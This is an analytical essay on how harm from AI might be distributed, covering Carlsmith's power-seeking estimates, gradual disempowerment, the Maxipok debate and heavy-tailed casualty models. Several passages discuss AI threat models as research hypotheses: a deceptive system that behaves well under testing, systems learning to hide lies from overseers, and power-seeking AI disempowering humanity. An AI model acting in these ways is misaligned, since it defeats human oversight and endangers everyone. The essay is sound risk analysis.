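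| Developers can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outdo the best humans at some tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
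| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The products in the last column reproduce his total of about 5%. They also imply how much probability he leaves for intermediate outcomes. Power-seeking AI systems have a 13.5% chance of doing more than $1 trillion of damage and a 5.4% chance of then disempowering nearly everyone. The difference, 8.1%, is the probability that failures do over $1 trillion of damage but people contain them. There is a further 7.3% chance that the first three premises hold but the damage stays below $1 trillion.

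Carlsmith thinks a trillion-dollar failure is more likely to stop short of disempowerment than to reach it, by three to two, so his distribution is clearly not all-or-nothing. The 8.1% covers a wide range of sizes, which he doesn't break down. For comparison, he puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and that of the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion, and cites an estimate of $16 trillion for Covid in the United States. The damage doesn't have to come from one event, because Carlsmith adds up the harm from all the systems involved. A hundred failures that cost $10 billion each would reach the threshold.

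But Carlsmith's distribution isn't a smooth power law either. For a rough comparison, disempowering humanity can be treated as a loss of $100 trillion, which is about one year of world output and a hundred times the trillion-dollar threshold. Under the ratio rule with α = 0.6, around the lowest exponent that Chen and Wang found in loss data, about 6% of losses above the threshold would reach $100 trillion. Carlsmith's figure is 40%, which would require an α of about 0.2. Valuing disempowerment at more than $100 trillion would push α lower still. His numbers fit better with a distribution that has substantial probability in the middle and a separate cluster at the top, where failures that pass a certain point tend to continue to full disempowerment.

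These figures are very uncertain, as he emphasises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In a May 2022 note, he raised his estimate of the total to more than 10% without specifying which premises had changed. The shape of the harm distribution depends on which ones did. If the chance that a trillion-dollar failure leads to disempowerment rises from 40% to 80%, the total doubles to about 10%, and the probability of large but contained failures falls from 8.1% to 2.7%. If the probability of the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, rises from 40% to 80% instead, both the total and the probability of contained failures double, the latter to 16.2%.

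Critics of the 5% total therefore don't necessarily dispute the shape of the distribution. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about the report, objected that 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident. Someone could agree with this and still expect most large failures to stay contained. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrives at about 5%. This shorter version goes straight from building dangerous systems to existential catastrophe, so we can't use it to work out the probability of a trillion-dollar failure that people contain.

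### Harms without a threshold

Carlsmith leaves out every harm that doesn't come from AI systems seeking power, and many of those harms have no natural threshold. Bales (2025) describes several in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. Criminals could use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and an attack on a power grid could cost much more. Language models might help small groups make biological weapons that they couldn't otherwise make. AI systems that run hospitals or electricity networks could fail by accident. Automation could lower wages or raise unemployment, temporarily or permanently.

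Misuse produces a graded range of harm because the total depends on many factors rather than a single contest. Attackers differ in skill and in what they want, some targets are much better defended than others, and an engineered disease might kill a handful of people or millions, depending on how it spreads and how quickly doctors respond. Even someone who fully accepts the takeover argument should expect misuse and accidents to put some probability on intermediate harms, in addition to the peak at the top.

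The most influential case against the takeover argument as a whole comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their central claim is that new technologies transform society only as fast as people and organisations can adopt them. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products that companies build with it and from the slow spread of those products. A jump in what a model can do in the laboratory is only the first stage, and the later stages take years or decades and happen at different times in different industries. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore deny that there is any threshold of capability beyond which the effects arrive suddenly, and they consider the usual conception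 of superintelligence incoherent.

If they are right, the premise of a fast gain in capability fails in the sense that matters for harm, because AI's power in the world would lag far behind its performance in the laboratory. Accidents and misuse of many different sizes would occur throughout the decades of adoption, and people could learn from each. This implies a graded distribution, but gives little indication of how heavy its tail is. Electricity and the internet also spread gradually, and modern societies now depend on them so heavily that a long worldwide failure would be a catastrophe. Their essay takes catastrophic risks seriously and recommends resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from shocks, as the main way to deal with them.

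The companion piece *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* presents the normal-technology view and the belief in superintelligence as rival worldviews, each of which can seem tautological to the people who hold it. This may be why one side finds slow adoption by ordinary businesses so much more convincing as evidence than the other does. Slow adoption is good evidence about how quickly firms change, but weaker evidence about a system that acts for itself, because such a system would not need to wait for firms to adopt it.

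### Gradual paths to an all-or-nothing end

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligence causes it in one abrupt event, as in the paperclip story. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

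She illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fabricated videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have survived the same attack, with harm in the middle of the range.

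Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly damage can spread, but not that it would be permanent. World output passed its pre-pandemic level within about two years. The step from a global crisis to an irreversible collapse is the weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis, and also the part that makes the outcome all-or-nothing.

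Bales reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit, which rules out much of the takeover story. He considers a *polycrisis*, a set of harms that interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of its parts. They interact because some of them reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Dealing with one crisis uses up money and attention that others need, as dealing with Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people may be able to protect themselves, which would give them less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone to agree on what is wrong.

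Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain so much power that nobody could remove them. People might hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time until no human controlled the overall result. And an AI system too weak to take over a healthy society might succeed in a damaged one. The third possibility links the middle of the distribution to its extreme end, because moderate harm makes an existential catastrophe more likely. But he also notes that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents later harm. He argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study and gives no probabilities, so we can't use his model to estimate how often a crisis would stop short of existential catastrophe.

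*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, focuses on the piecemeal loss of control. States, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or planning a takeover. Companies and governments may gain by replacing people with AI, and, as Bales points out, those that refuse may lose out to competitors. The process could take decades and kill nobody, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could still become total and permanent.

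Slow harm can still be all-or-nothing, although these arguments are often contrasted with sudden takeover as though it had to be graded. The distribution of harm describes final outcomes, however long they take to arrive. Suppose, as an invented example, that society's ability to cope with AI has levels from 0, permanent collapse, to 10, lasting safety, and starts at 8. Each year it moves up or down one level with equal probability, until it reaches 0 or 10 and stays there. This takes 16 years on average, and the chance of collapse is 20%. After five years, there is still a 62.5% chance that society is somewhere between the two ends. The distribution is therefore graded over a short period but eventually becomes all-or-nothing.

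Fast harm can likewise be graded, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Graded end | All-or-nothing end |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A cyberattack or engineered pandemic, with a toll that depends on the target and the response | A superintelligence takes control within days |
| **Slow** | Accidents and job losses as firms adopt AI over decades | Gradual disempowerment, or accumulated damage followed by collapse |

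Slow harm remains graded only if society can stay at a moderate level of damage or recover from it. It can if people repair what went wrong after each setback. If each setback instead makes the next one harder to deal with, moderate damage eventually leads to the worst outcome.

### Do people learn from failures in time?

People who expect a graded range of harm can point to times when societies have corrected course or held back on a technology. Carlsmith, who takes the takeover argument seriously, gives several examples. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than was sensible. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and societies have largely refused to clone human beings. A frightening AI failure could bring product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on certain systems. Cappelen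 and colleagues suggest preparing to use AI accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems, though they think such a ban would be difficult because every country would have to agree.

Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the treacherous turn by arguing that, in practice, organisations don't give an AI system control over important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system's badly chosen goals would therefore become apparent while it could do only limited damage.

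The other side replies that a deceptive system would pass exactly these tests. Carlsmith expects developers to reject obviously useless or disobedient systems. The dangerous ones would be useful and seem well behaved, and the pressure to use them would be strong. He also doubts that warning shots would be enough. Penalising a system for lying might teach it only to avoid lies that people can detect. Warnings might also become rarer as systems become more capable, which would look like progress. Some companies or governments would carry on regardless, because they judged the risk to be small or feared falling behind. He observes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed about global warming in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem decades later.

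The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related criticism in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, when they should ask whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Containing a failure doesn't achieve this, because even if the systems that caused it are gone, someone could build others the following year.

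The probability of intermediate harm therefore depends on how much people learn from each failure. Suppose each large failure has a 10% chance of ending in disempowerment and people learn nothing from those they contain. Over ten failures, the chance of disempowerment reaches 65%. If they instead learn enough after each one to halve the danger from the next, the chance is only about 19%, and most of the probability stays with large failures that people survive without losing control.

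## Is the long-run value of the future itself all or nothing?

Even if people contain every dangerous AI failure, the future could be worth a great deal or very little. Philosophers who give heavy weight to the distant future disagree about how much surviving civilisations would differ in value. If nearly all surviving civilisations would end up about equally good, the value of the future is all-or-nothing, and the best way to improve it is to prevent existential catastrophes. If they would differ widely, there are other ways to improve the future, and some of these may conflict with preventing catastrophe.

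### Bostrom's Maxipok rule

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Assadi trace the all-or-nothing view to Bostrom's 2003 article "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom argued there that people who judge outcomes by total wellbeing and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

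Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed that the distant future matters most but doubted that Maxipok follows. He pointed to *trajectory changes*, which are lasting shifts in how the future unfolds. For example, the US Constitution would have been different if a different group of men had written it, and later generations have found it hard to change. Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, but a small, permanent improvement in social norms would also be a trajectory change. Extinction is the bigger problem, but this doesn't show that a given amount of effort achieves the most when spent on preventing it.

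In an e-mail that Beckstead published with his post, Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and one very bad, and less useful if many equally plausible scenarios vary continuously in value. He thought that extinction fitted the two-category picture well, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. But he accepted that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them.

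### From Dichotomy to Maxipok

Dichotomy is MacAskill and Assadi's precise version of Bostrom's two categories. It combines two claims, that the values of possible futures form two clusters and that no action can move the future outside them. Both claims require a way to measure value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines value through gambles, so that one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and near-term extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the worse one.

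MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions to get from Dichotomy to Maxipok: that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the low cluster, and that differences in value within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

They then split the benefit of any action x into two parts, by comparing it with a baseline b in which people waste the time or money they control:

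gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it, where a future with a catastrophe has a value of zero. The first term, *existential impact*, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, *trajectory impact*, is the gain from making a surviving future better. If Maxipok is right, then in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that does nearly the most good overall also has nearly the highest existential impact.

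One of their examples shows how the rule can go wrong. Advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. Here Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95 × Kb, so:

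gain = 0.01 × Kb + 1 × (−0.05 × Kb) = −0.04 × Kb

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, at a net loss of 4% of Kb. When we measure value by gambles, a certain loss of 5% is as bad as an extra 5% chance of extinction, but the government removes only a 1% chance. If the original risk had been above 5%, the world government would have been the better choice.

A future worth 95% of the best one would still belong to the high cluster on most graphs. So Maxipok can fail even when the distribution is clearly bimodal, unless differences in value within that cluster are small compared with the changes in risk that people can achieve. Suppose survival is already very likely and the best available policy cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A policy that made the surviving future 0.5% better would do about five times as much good.

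The example also depends on the world government lasting. If it fell after 1,000 years of a million-year future, and value were spread evenly over time, the loss would shrink from 5% to 0.005%, and removing the extinction risk would easily be worth that loss. Some people defend Maxipok by arguing that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe eventually fade in this way. MacAskill and Assadi reply that permanent *lock-in* of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can make exact copies of themselves and check later versions against stored originals. The estimate that lock-in is this likely is a judgement about technology that doesn't exist yet, but Maxipok's defenders need an equally speculative judgement that no such lock-in will happen.

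### Do surviving societies converge?

Bostrom's remark about civilisations approaching the best path suggests one argument for Dichotomy. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%, so none would end up in between.

MacAskill and Assadi ask what would happen if one immortal dictator held all power. He might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments because he didn't want them to change his mind. Such a society could have almost any value, depending on what he wanted.

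A subtler version of the argument relies on wealth. Each additional purchase people make for themselves tends to satisfy them less than the last, whereas the satisfaction of doing good may keep growing in proportion to spending. People with astronomical wealth would then devote almost all of it to doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly. But some selfish wants have no limit. Someone might want to own as many galaxies as possible, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. People may also be wrong about what is good and spend their fortunes on, for example, ever more temples to their god. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect that most resources will go to wants without limit, but little reason to expect those wants to be good.

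A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a partial defence. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to pool their evidence, and their moral views might converge as a result. The commenter acknowledged that this doesn't apply to people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't make their goals converge.

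### Does value have a low ceiling?

Convergence would be unnecessary if a nearly ideal future were easy to reach. If a hundred billion people lived in freedom and great happiness, without war or environmental destruction, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that value has an upper limit and that such a society already comes close to it. If most surviving civilisations would also come close, the value of the future depends mainly on whether civilisation survives.

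The limit has to fall within a narrow range. If it is too high, most civilisations won't get near it, and if it is too low, the present world is already close to it and survival would add little value. It also matters what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain many alien civilisations, humanity could add only a tiny fraction to the total. Over such a small range, the curve that levels off towards the limit is practically straight, so a human future twice as large would be almost twice as valuable, as if there were no limit.

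The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two versions of this view. One limits the value of good things and the harm of bad things separately, then adds the two. If the limits are similar and low, using as little as one part in 10²² of all resources for bad purposes is enough to prevent a mostly great future. The other subtracts bad from good, then limits the result. This makes a nearly ideal future plausibly easy to reach, so this version supports Dichotomy. But it implies that a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible, though someone with strong intuitions about the happy society might accept it.

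MacAskill and Assadi think it fairly plausible that ten times as many people in agony is ten times as bad, even if ten times as many happy people is not ten times as good. If harm has no limit, the value of the future can range far below zero instead of falling into two clusters. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and a civilisation that used them all to create suffering would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy society is good. Even a tiny probability of that outcome would outweigh all the likely benefits of survival. Survival would then be bad on average, and reducing the risk of extinction would do harm.

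### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also be true without convergence or a ceiling if the best use of matter and energy produced vastly more value than any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium is whatever physical system generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that devoted itself to valorium would have an enormously good future, and every other civilisation would be close to worthless by comparison. For dichotomy to hold in this way, MacAskill and Assadi require other worthwhile uses to be, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the best ones.

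Even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, that doesn't show that the future's value is all or nothing. Almost no possible arrangement of metal is a working car, but General Motors makes cars because its engineers choose arrangements deliberately. A heavy-tailed distribution of value isn't enough to show it either, since whether the best uses of matter are ten times or ten thousand times as good as the rest depends on exactly how heavy the tail is and where it stops.

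The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, though twice is far less than a thousand times. Perceived brightness and loudness rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that experiences differ less than their causes do. Most of us would also prefer ten years as good as our best moments to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. But humans didn't evolve to be happy, so other kinds of mind might be capable of far more happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given how little anyone knows about minds that don't yet exist.

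In earlier work, MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to expect most futures to fall far short of the best. They suggest that value may be the *product* of many factors, such as how a society treats digital minds and how large a population it chooses, so that one serious mistake loses most of the value. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are five such factors, that a civilisation has an even chance of getting each one right, and that each mistake destroys 90% of the remaining value. It would get all five right about 3% of the time. About 16% of the time it would make exactly one mistake and achieve a tenth of the possible value, and in the remaining 81% of cases it would achieve at most a hundredth.

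This distribution is quite close to Dichotomy, but most of the civilisations in the low cluster have survived. Preventing extinction would therefore be only a small part of reaching the high cluster. In a comment on their summary, Carl Shulman argued that if value is this fragile, most improvements achieve little, because raising a future from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth still leaves it almost worthless. He thought there was more to gain by preventing something like a permanent dictatorship in worlds that would otherwise converge on the best outcome. MacAskill replied that this depends on how many factors a society must get right. Shulman's argument would hold with a hundred, but with five, a society might already have four right, and correcting the last could be worth a great deal.

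### Divided resources and uncertain models

MacAskill and Assadi also make two general objections to Dichotomy. One is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. Because the distances are so great, a group might be able to defend its star system against much stronger attackers, so the original division could last indefinitely. If some groups produced valorium and others didn't, the future could have any value from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on their shares. People today might be able to influence those shares slightly, which would improve the future without preventing an existential catastrophe.

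A forum commenter pointed out that the number of groups matters. Suppose each group independently has a 50% chance of using its resources in the best way. With four equal groups, there is an 87.5% chance that the future achieves a quarter, a half or three quarters of the possible value. With 10,000 groups, the future would almost always achieve between 48% and 52% of the possible value. Almost all surviving futures would then have nearly the same value, which supports Dichotomy's claim about shape.

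It doesn't necessarily support the claim about influence. If better moral education raised each group's chance from 50% to 55%, the whole cluster would move up and the future would be a tenth more valuable. The commenter expected the average to be hard to influence, which may be true but is a separate assumption. The groups also might not be independent, since they would all descend from the same civilisation and might share its mistakes.

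The other objection is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how much better the best uses of resources are. Someone who gives some credence to models with two clusters of outcomes and some to models without them should average over both, which puts some probability on outcomes in the middle. Uncertainty about the probability of doom doesn't have this effect on an all-or-nothing distribution, but here the models differ in the shape of the distribution.

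MacAskill and Assadi concede that this argument is "too quick", because the models may also differ in how much is at stake. Suppose two models are equally likely to be right. In the first, the future is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. Averaging the two models puts half the probability on values between the extremes. But if the high value in the first model is 1,000 instead of 1, every future in the second is practically worthless by comparison. The average then gives a 25% chance of 1,000 and a 75% chance of something close to zero, so it is dichotomous again.

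Whether the stakes are higher under Dichotomy depends on how to compare value between moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method for this. MacAskill and Assadi try five. None makes the best futures more valuable if value has a ceiling, but two do if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi resist this result because the same reasoning applies beyond a thousandfold difference. A theory with a 100,000-fold difference would carry even more weight, and one with a ten-billion-fold difference more still. Unless people's confidence in these theories fell just as quickly, the expected value would grow without limit, as in the St. Petersburg game. This is a good reason to distrust the two methods, but it doesn't show which method is right. The objection from divided resources is stronger because it doesn't depend on comparing moral theories.

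### A weaker form of Dichotomy

In the most detailed reply to MacAskill and Assadi on the forum (also in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Owen Cotton-Barratt questions whether they have chosen the right target. He argues that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so people should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. He says their precise version is much stronger than the one he once broadly accepted, and needs an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy to support it. He also wanted more practical guidance on finding better actions, and evidence that following it would beat following Maxipok.

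He instead makes the weaker claim that most possible lock-ins that would lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been without any lock-in, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. If this is right, cases like the world government, with a permanent loss of only 5%, are unusual. Following maxipok would then usually mean preventing bad lock-ins, including many that MacAskill and Assadi worry about, such as permanent dictatorships. Bostrom made the same connection in 2013, when he told Beckstead that becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state is an existential risk.

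Cotton-Barratt presents the weaker claim as an intuition and allows for exceptions, including a universe divided equally between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't. His criticism also doesn't refute the arithmetic of the world-government example. Anyone choosing between a small reduction in risk and avoiding a modest but permanent loss of value still has to compare the two, and Maxipok gives the wrong answer when the loss is larger. If the weaker claim is true, such choices are rarer, and Maxipok remains a reasonable rule of thumb.

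Even if the future's value falls into two clusters, avoiding catastrophe need not be the only goal. In an earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt sketched a distribution with substantial probability near zero, substantial probability on great futures of similar value, and a small chance of terrible ones. He thought partly great futures were unlikely, because groups that divided the universe could trade with each other. He argued that a great future requires so many correct decisions that no civilisation would make them all by luck, so it needs a decision process that reliably finds and corrects its own mistakes. He therefore proposed making the world more likely to develop such a process, as a second aim alongside avoiding catastrophe. Another commenter defended Maxipok on practical grounds, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find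 it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

### Future value and near-term deaths

Dichotomy concerns the value of the long-run future, so it does not require a bimodal distribution of deaths from AI in the coming decades. Under Distribution B, the invented graded distribution described earlier, disasters of every size are possible and there is a 0.5% chance that everyone dies. Suppose that human extinction would leave the future worthless, but that the survivors of any smaller disaster would rebuild and eventually create a nearly ideal civilisation. The future would then have a 0.5% chance of being worth nothing and a 99.5% chance of being worth almost the maximum, even though the distribution of deaths is graded.

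Conversely, long-run value could vary continuously even if deaths are all or nothing. Under Distribution A, either everyone dies or nobody does. If nobody dies, people might still divide space among groups with very different values, or settle permanently into a society that is only moderately good.

Even human extinction wouldn't determine the value of the future. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if AI systems killed everyone and continued without us, a civilisation of human origin would still exist. Its value could be negative, zero or highly positive, depending on what the AI systems did with the resources they controlled.

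## When do a threshold and a heavy tail give the same distribution?

Arguments for all-or-nothing harm usually rely on a threshold, such as the point at which AI systems could overpower everyone else. A threshold can also produce a heavy tail, which covers every size of harm without a sharp boundary. And a heavy tail can produce a spike at extinction, because the death toll cannot exceed the human population.

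### What a cap does to a heavy tail

Distribution B, the invented graded distribution, includes a 0.5% chance of extinction. This is the probability that its power law, without a cap, would place on tolls larger than the human population:

P(X > 8 billion) = 0.45 × (1 million / 8 billion)^0.5 = 0.45 × 0.0112 ≈ 0.5%

*Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) derives the general result of moving this excess to the cap, using epidemics as an example. If every event exceeds a starting size l and the cap is h, the distribution is a power law that stops at h, plus a point mass of (l/h)^α at h. For B, this point mass is multiplied by 0.45, the chance of exceeding the starting size.

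The 0.5% chance of extinction accounts for 40 million of B's 80 million expected deaths. When α is below 1 and the cap is far above the starting size, extinction's share of expected deaths is about 1 − α, so a heavier tail makes that share larger.

There are other ways to impose a cap. One is to cut the curve off at 8 billion and scale up the remaining probabilities to make up for what was lost. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, instead transform the death toll x into a quantity z that has no upper limit:

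z = l − h × ln((h − x) / (h − l))

For small tolls, z is almost the same as x, but it goes to infinity as x approaches h. They fit a power law to z and convert the results back into deaths. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) had recommended this method because the transformation is smooth, unlike a simple cut-off. Corral replies that it isn't smooth in the relevant sense. Every value of z above about 4.6 times the world population converts to a toll within 1% of the cap, so probability piles up just below extinction. He sees no physical reason for so many epidemics to kill nearly everyone.

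The economist Robin Hanson considers a softer limit. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, lets S be the strength of a disaster, measured by the deaths it would cause in an unlimited population, and T the number of people alive. With a hard cutoff, deaths D equal whichever of S and T is smaller. With a soft cutoff:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Under the soft cutoff, a disaster with S equal to T kills half of humanity instead of everyone. This cutoff assumes that people differ greatly in their ability to survive, for example because some live in remote places or have stores of food, whereas the hard cutoff assumes that they hardly differ. Hanson also assumes that humanity needs about 100 survivors near one another to recover.

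Applying all four methods to B gives very different chances of extinction:

| How the curve ends | More than 100 million deaths | More than 4 billion deaths | Fewer than 100 survivors | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess moved to the cap, as in B | 4.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 80 million |
| Logarithmic transformation | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 71 million |
| Soft cutoff | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.00006% | 63 million |
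| Cut off and scaled up | 4.0% | 0.2% | practically zero | 40 million |

The curves are nearly the same up to 100 million deaths, so records of past disasters are little help in choosing between them. Corral shows this with 72 historical epidemics, using an exponent of 0.62. Most of his curves separate only above about 1 billion deaths, and the chance that a record of 72 epidemics would include at least one that large is roughly 1%. Depending on the curve, the average toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people ranges from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. He concludes that calculating this average is pointless, because the answer reflects the chosen model rather than the data. He also thinks the world population is too high a cap for epidemics, which don't reach everyone.

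Hanson's hard cutoff gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a war kills everyone, and his soft cutoff gives a chance of less than 1 in 3 million. Which cutoff suits AI better depends on what causes the deaths. A cyberattack on the food supply would leave some people much better placed to survive than others, which favours the soft cutoff. An AI system that deliberately hunted down survivors would remove much of that variation, giving a result closer to B's spike.

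### Peaks that depend on the scale

The number of peaks in a distribution can change without any change in the probabilities. Suppose that half of all AI disasters are accidents and half are attacks, and that death tolls in each group follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1,000 for accidents and 10 million for attacks.

| Deaths | Probability of this range | Average chance of any one exact toll in the range |
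|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 4% | 1 in 2,100 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 27% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 18% | 1 in 49,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 20 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4% | 1 in 21 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 27% | 1 in 34 million |
| 10 million to 100 million | 18% | 1 in 490 million |

A graph with a linear scale shows the probability per death, as in the last column. This only ever falls, so the graph has a single peak at zero. A graph with a logarithmic scale gives each tenfold range the same width, as in the middle column, and has two clear peaks, one near 1,000 deaths and one near 10 million. If f(x) is the density on the linear scale, the density on the logarithmic scale is:

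g(log₁₀ x) = x × f(x) × ln 10

Multiplying by x raises the right-hand side of the graph, where the ranges are wider. Biophysicists use this effect deliberately. *Allosteric activation of vinculin by talin*, a study of how two proteins bind, uses a logarithmic scale to plot how long they stay bound, so that two overlapping exponential processes appear as separate peaks.

A logarithmic scale also cannot show zero, so a graph of Distribution A, the invented all-or-nothing case, would leave out the 99% chance that nobody dies. Exceedance probabilities avoid both problems. In the example with accidents and attacks, the chance of more than 10,000 deaths is 50.0% and the chance of more than 100,000 is 49.5%, whichever scale the graph uses. Someone who claims that harm is bimodal should therefore name the range they expect to be nearly empty.

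### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect sudden jumps in AI systems directly to heavy-tailed damage. The model has a *control parameter*, which might stand for the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on a system's safeguards. Perrier calls it α, but c avoids confusion with the tail exponent. It fluctuates at random around a critical value c\*. Below c\*, the system stays in a safe state. Above c\*, it jumps to a new state x(c), and the loss Y depends on how extreme that state is:

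Y = 0 if c < c\*

Y = g(x(c)) if c ≥ c\*

Perrier's theorem then relates the probability of a large loss to the probability of crossing the threshold:

P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c\* + η(y))

Here η(y) is an offset that shrinks to zero as y grows. If the theorem holds, the chance of an extremely large loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing, so limiting one also limits the other. The theorem requires that c have some chance of falling on either side of the threshold and that the loss rise steadily with the size of the state. The proof also assumes that the state becomes infinitely large as c approaches c\* from above.

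These conditions can match only over a limited range of loss sizes, because the chance of crossing the threshold is fixed, while the chance of a loss exceeding y must fall towards zero as y grows, unless some losses are infinite. How far they match depends on what happens beyond the threshold, which is easier to see if c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that the threshold is at 0.99 and every crossing kills all 8 billion people. The chance of exceeding any smaller death toll is then the chance of crossing, 1%. This is Distribution A, and the theorem's equation holds with an offset of zero.

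Now suppose that the threshold is at 0.55 and that damage is greatest just beyond it, in line with the assumption in Perrier's proof:

Y = 1 million × (0.45 / (c − 0.55))²

The toll exceeds y only when c is above 0.55 by less than 0.45 × (1 million / y)^0.5. Since c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is the width of that interval:

P(Y > y) = 0.45 × (1 million / y)^0.5

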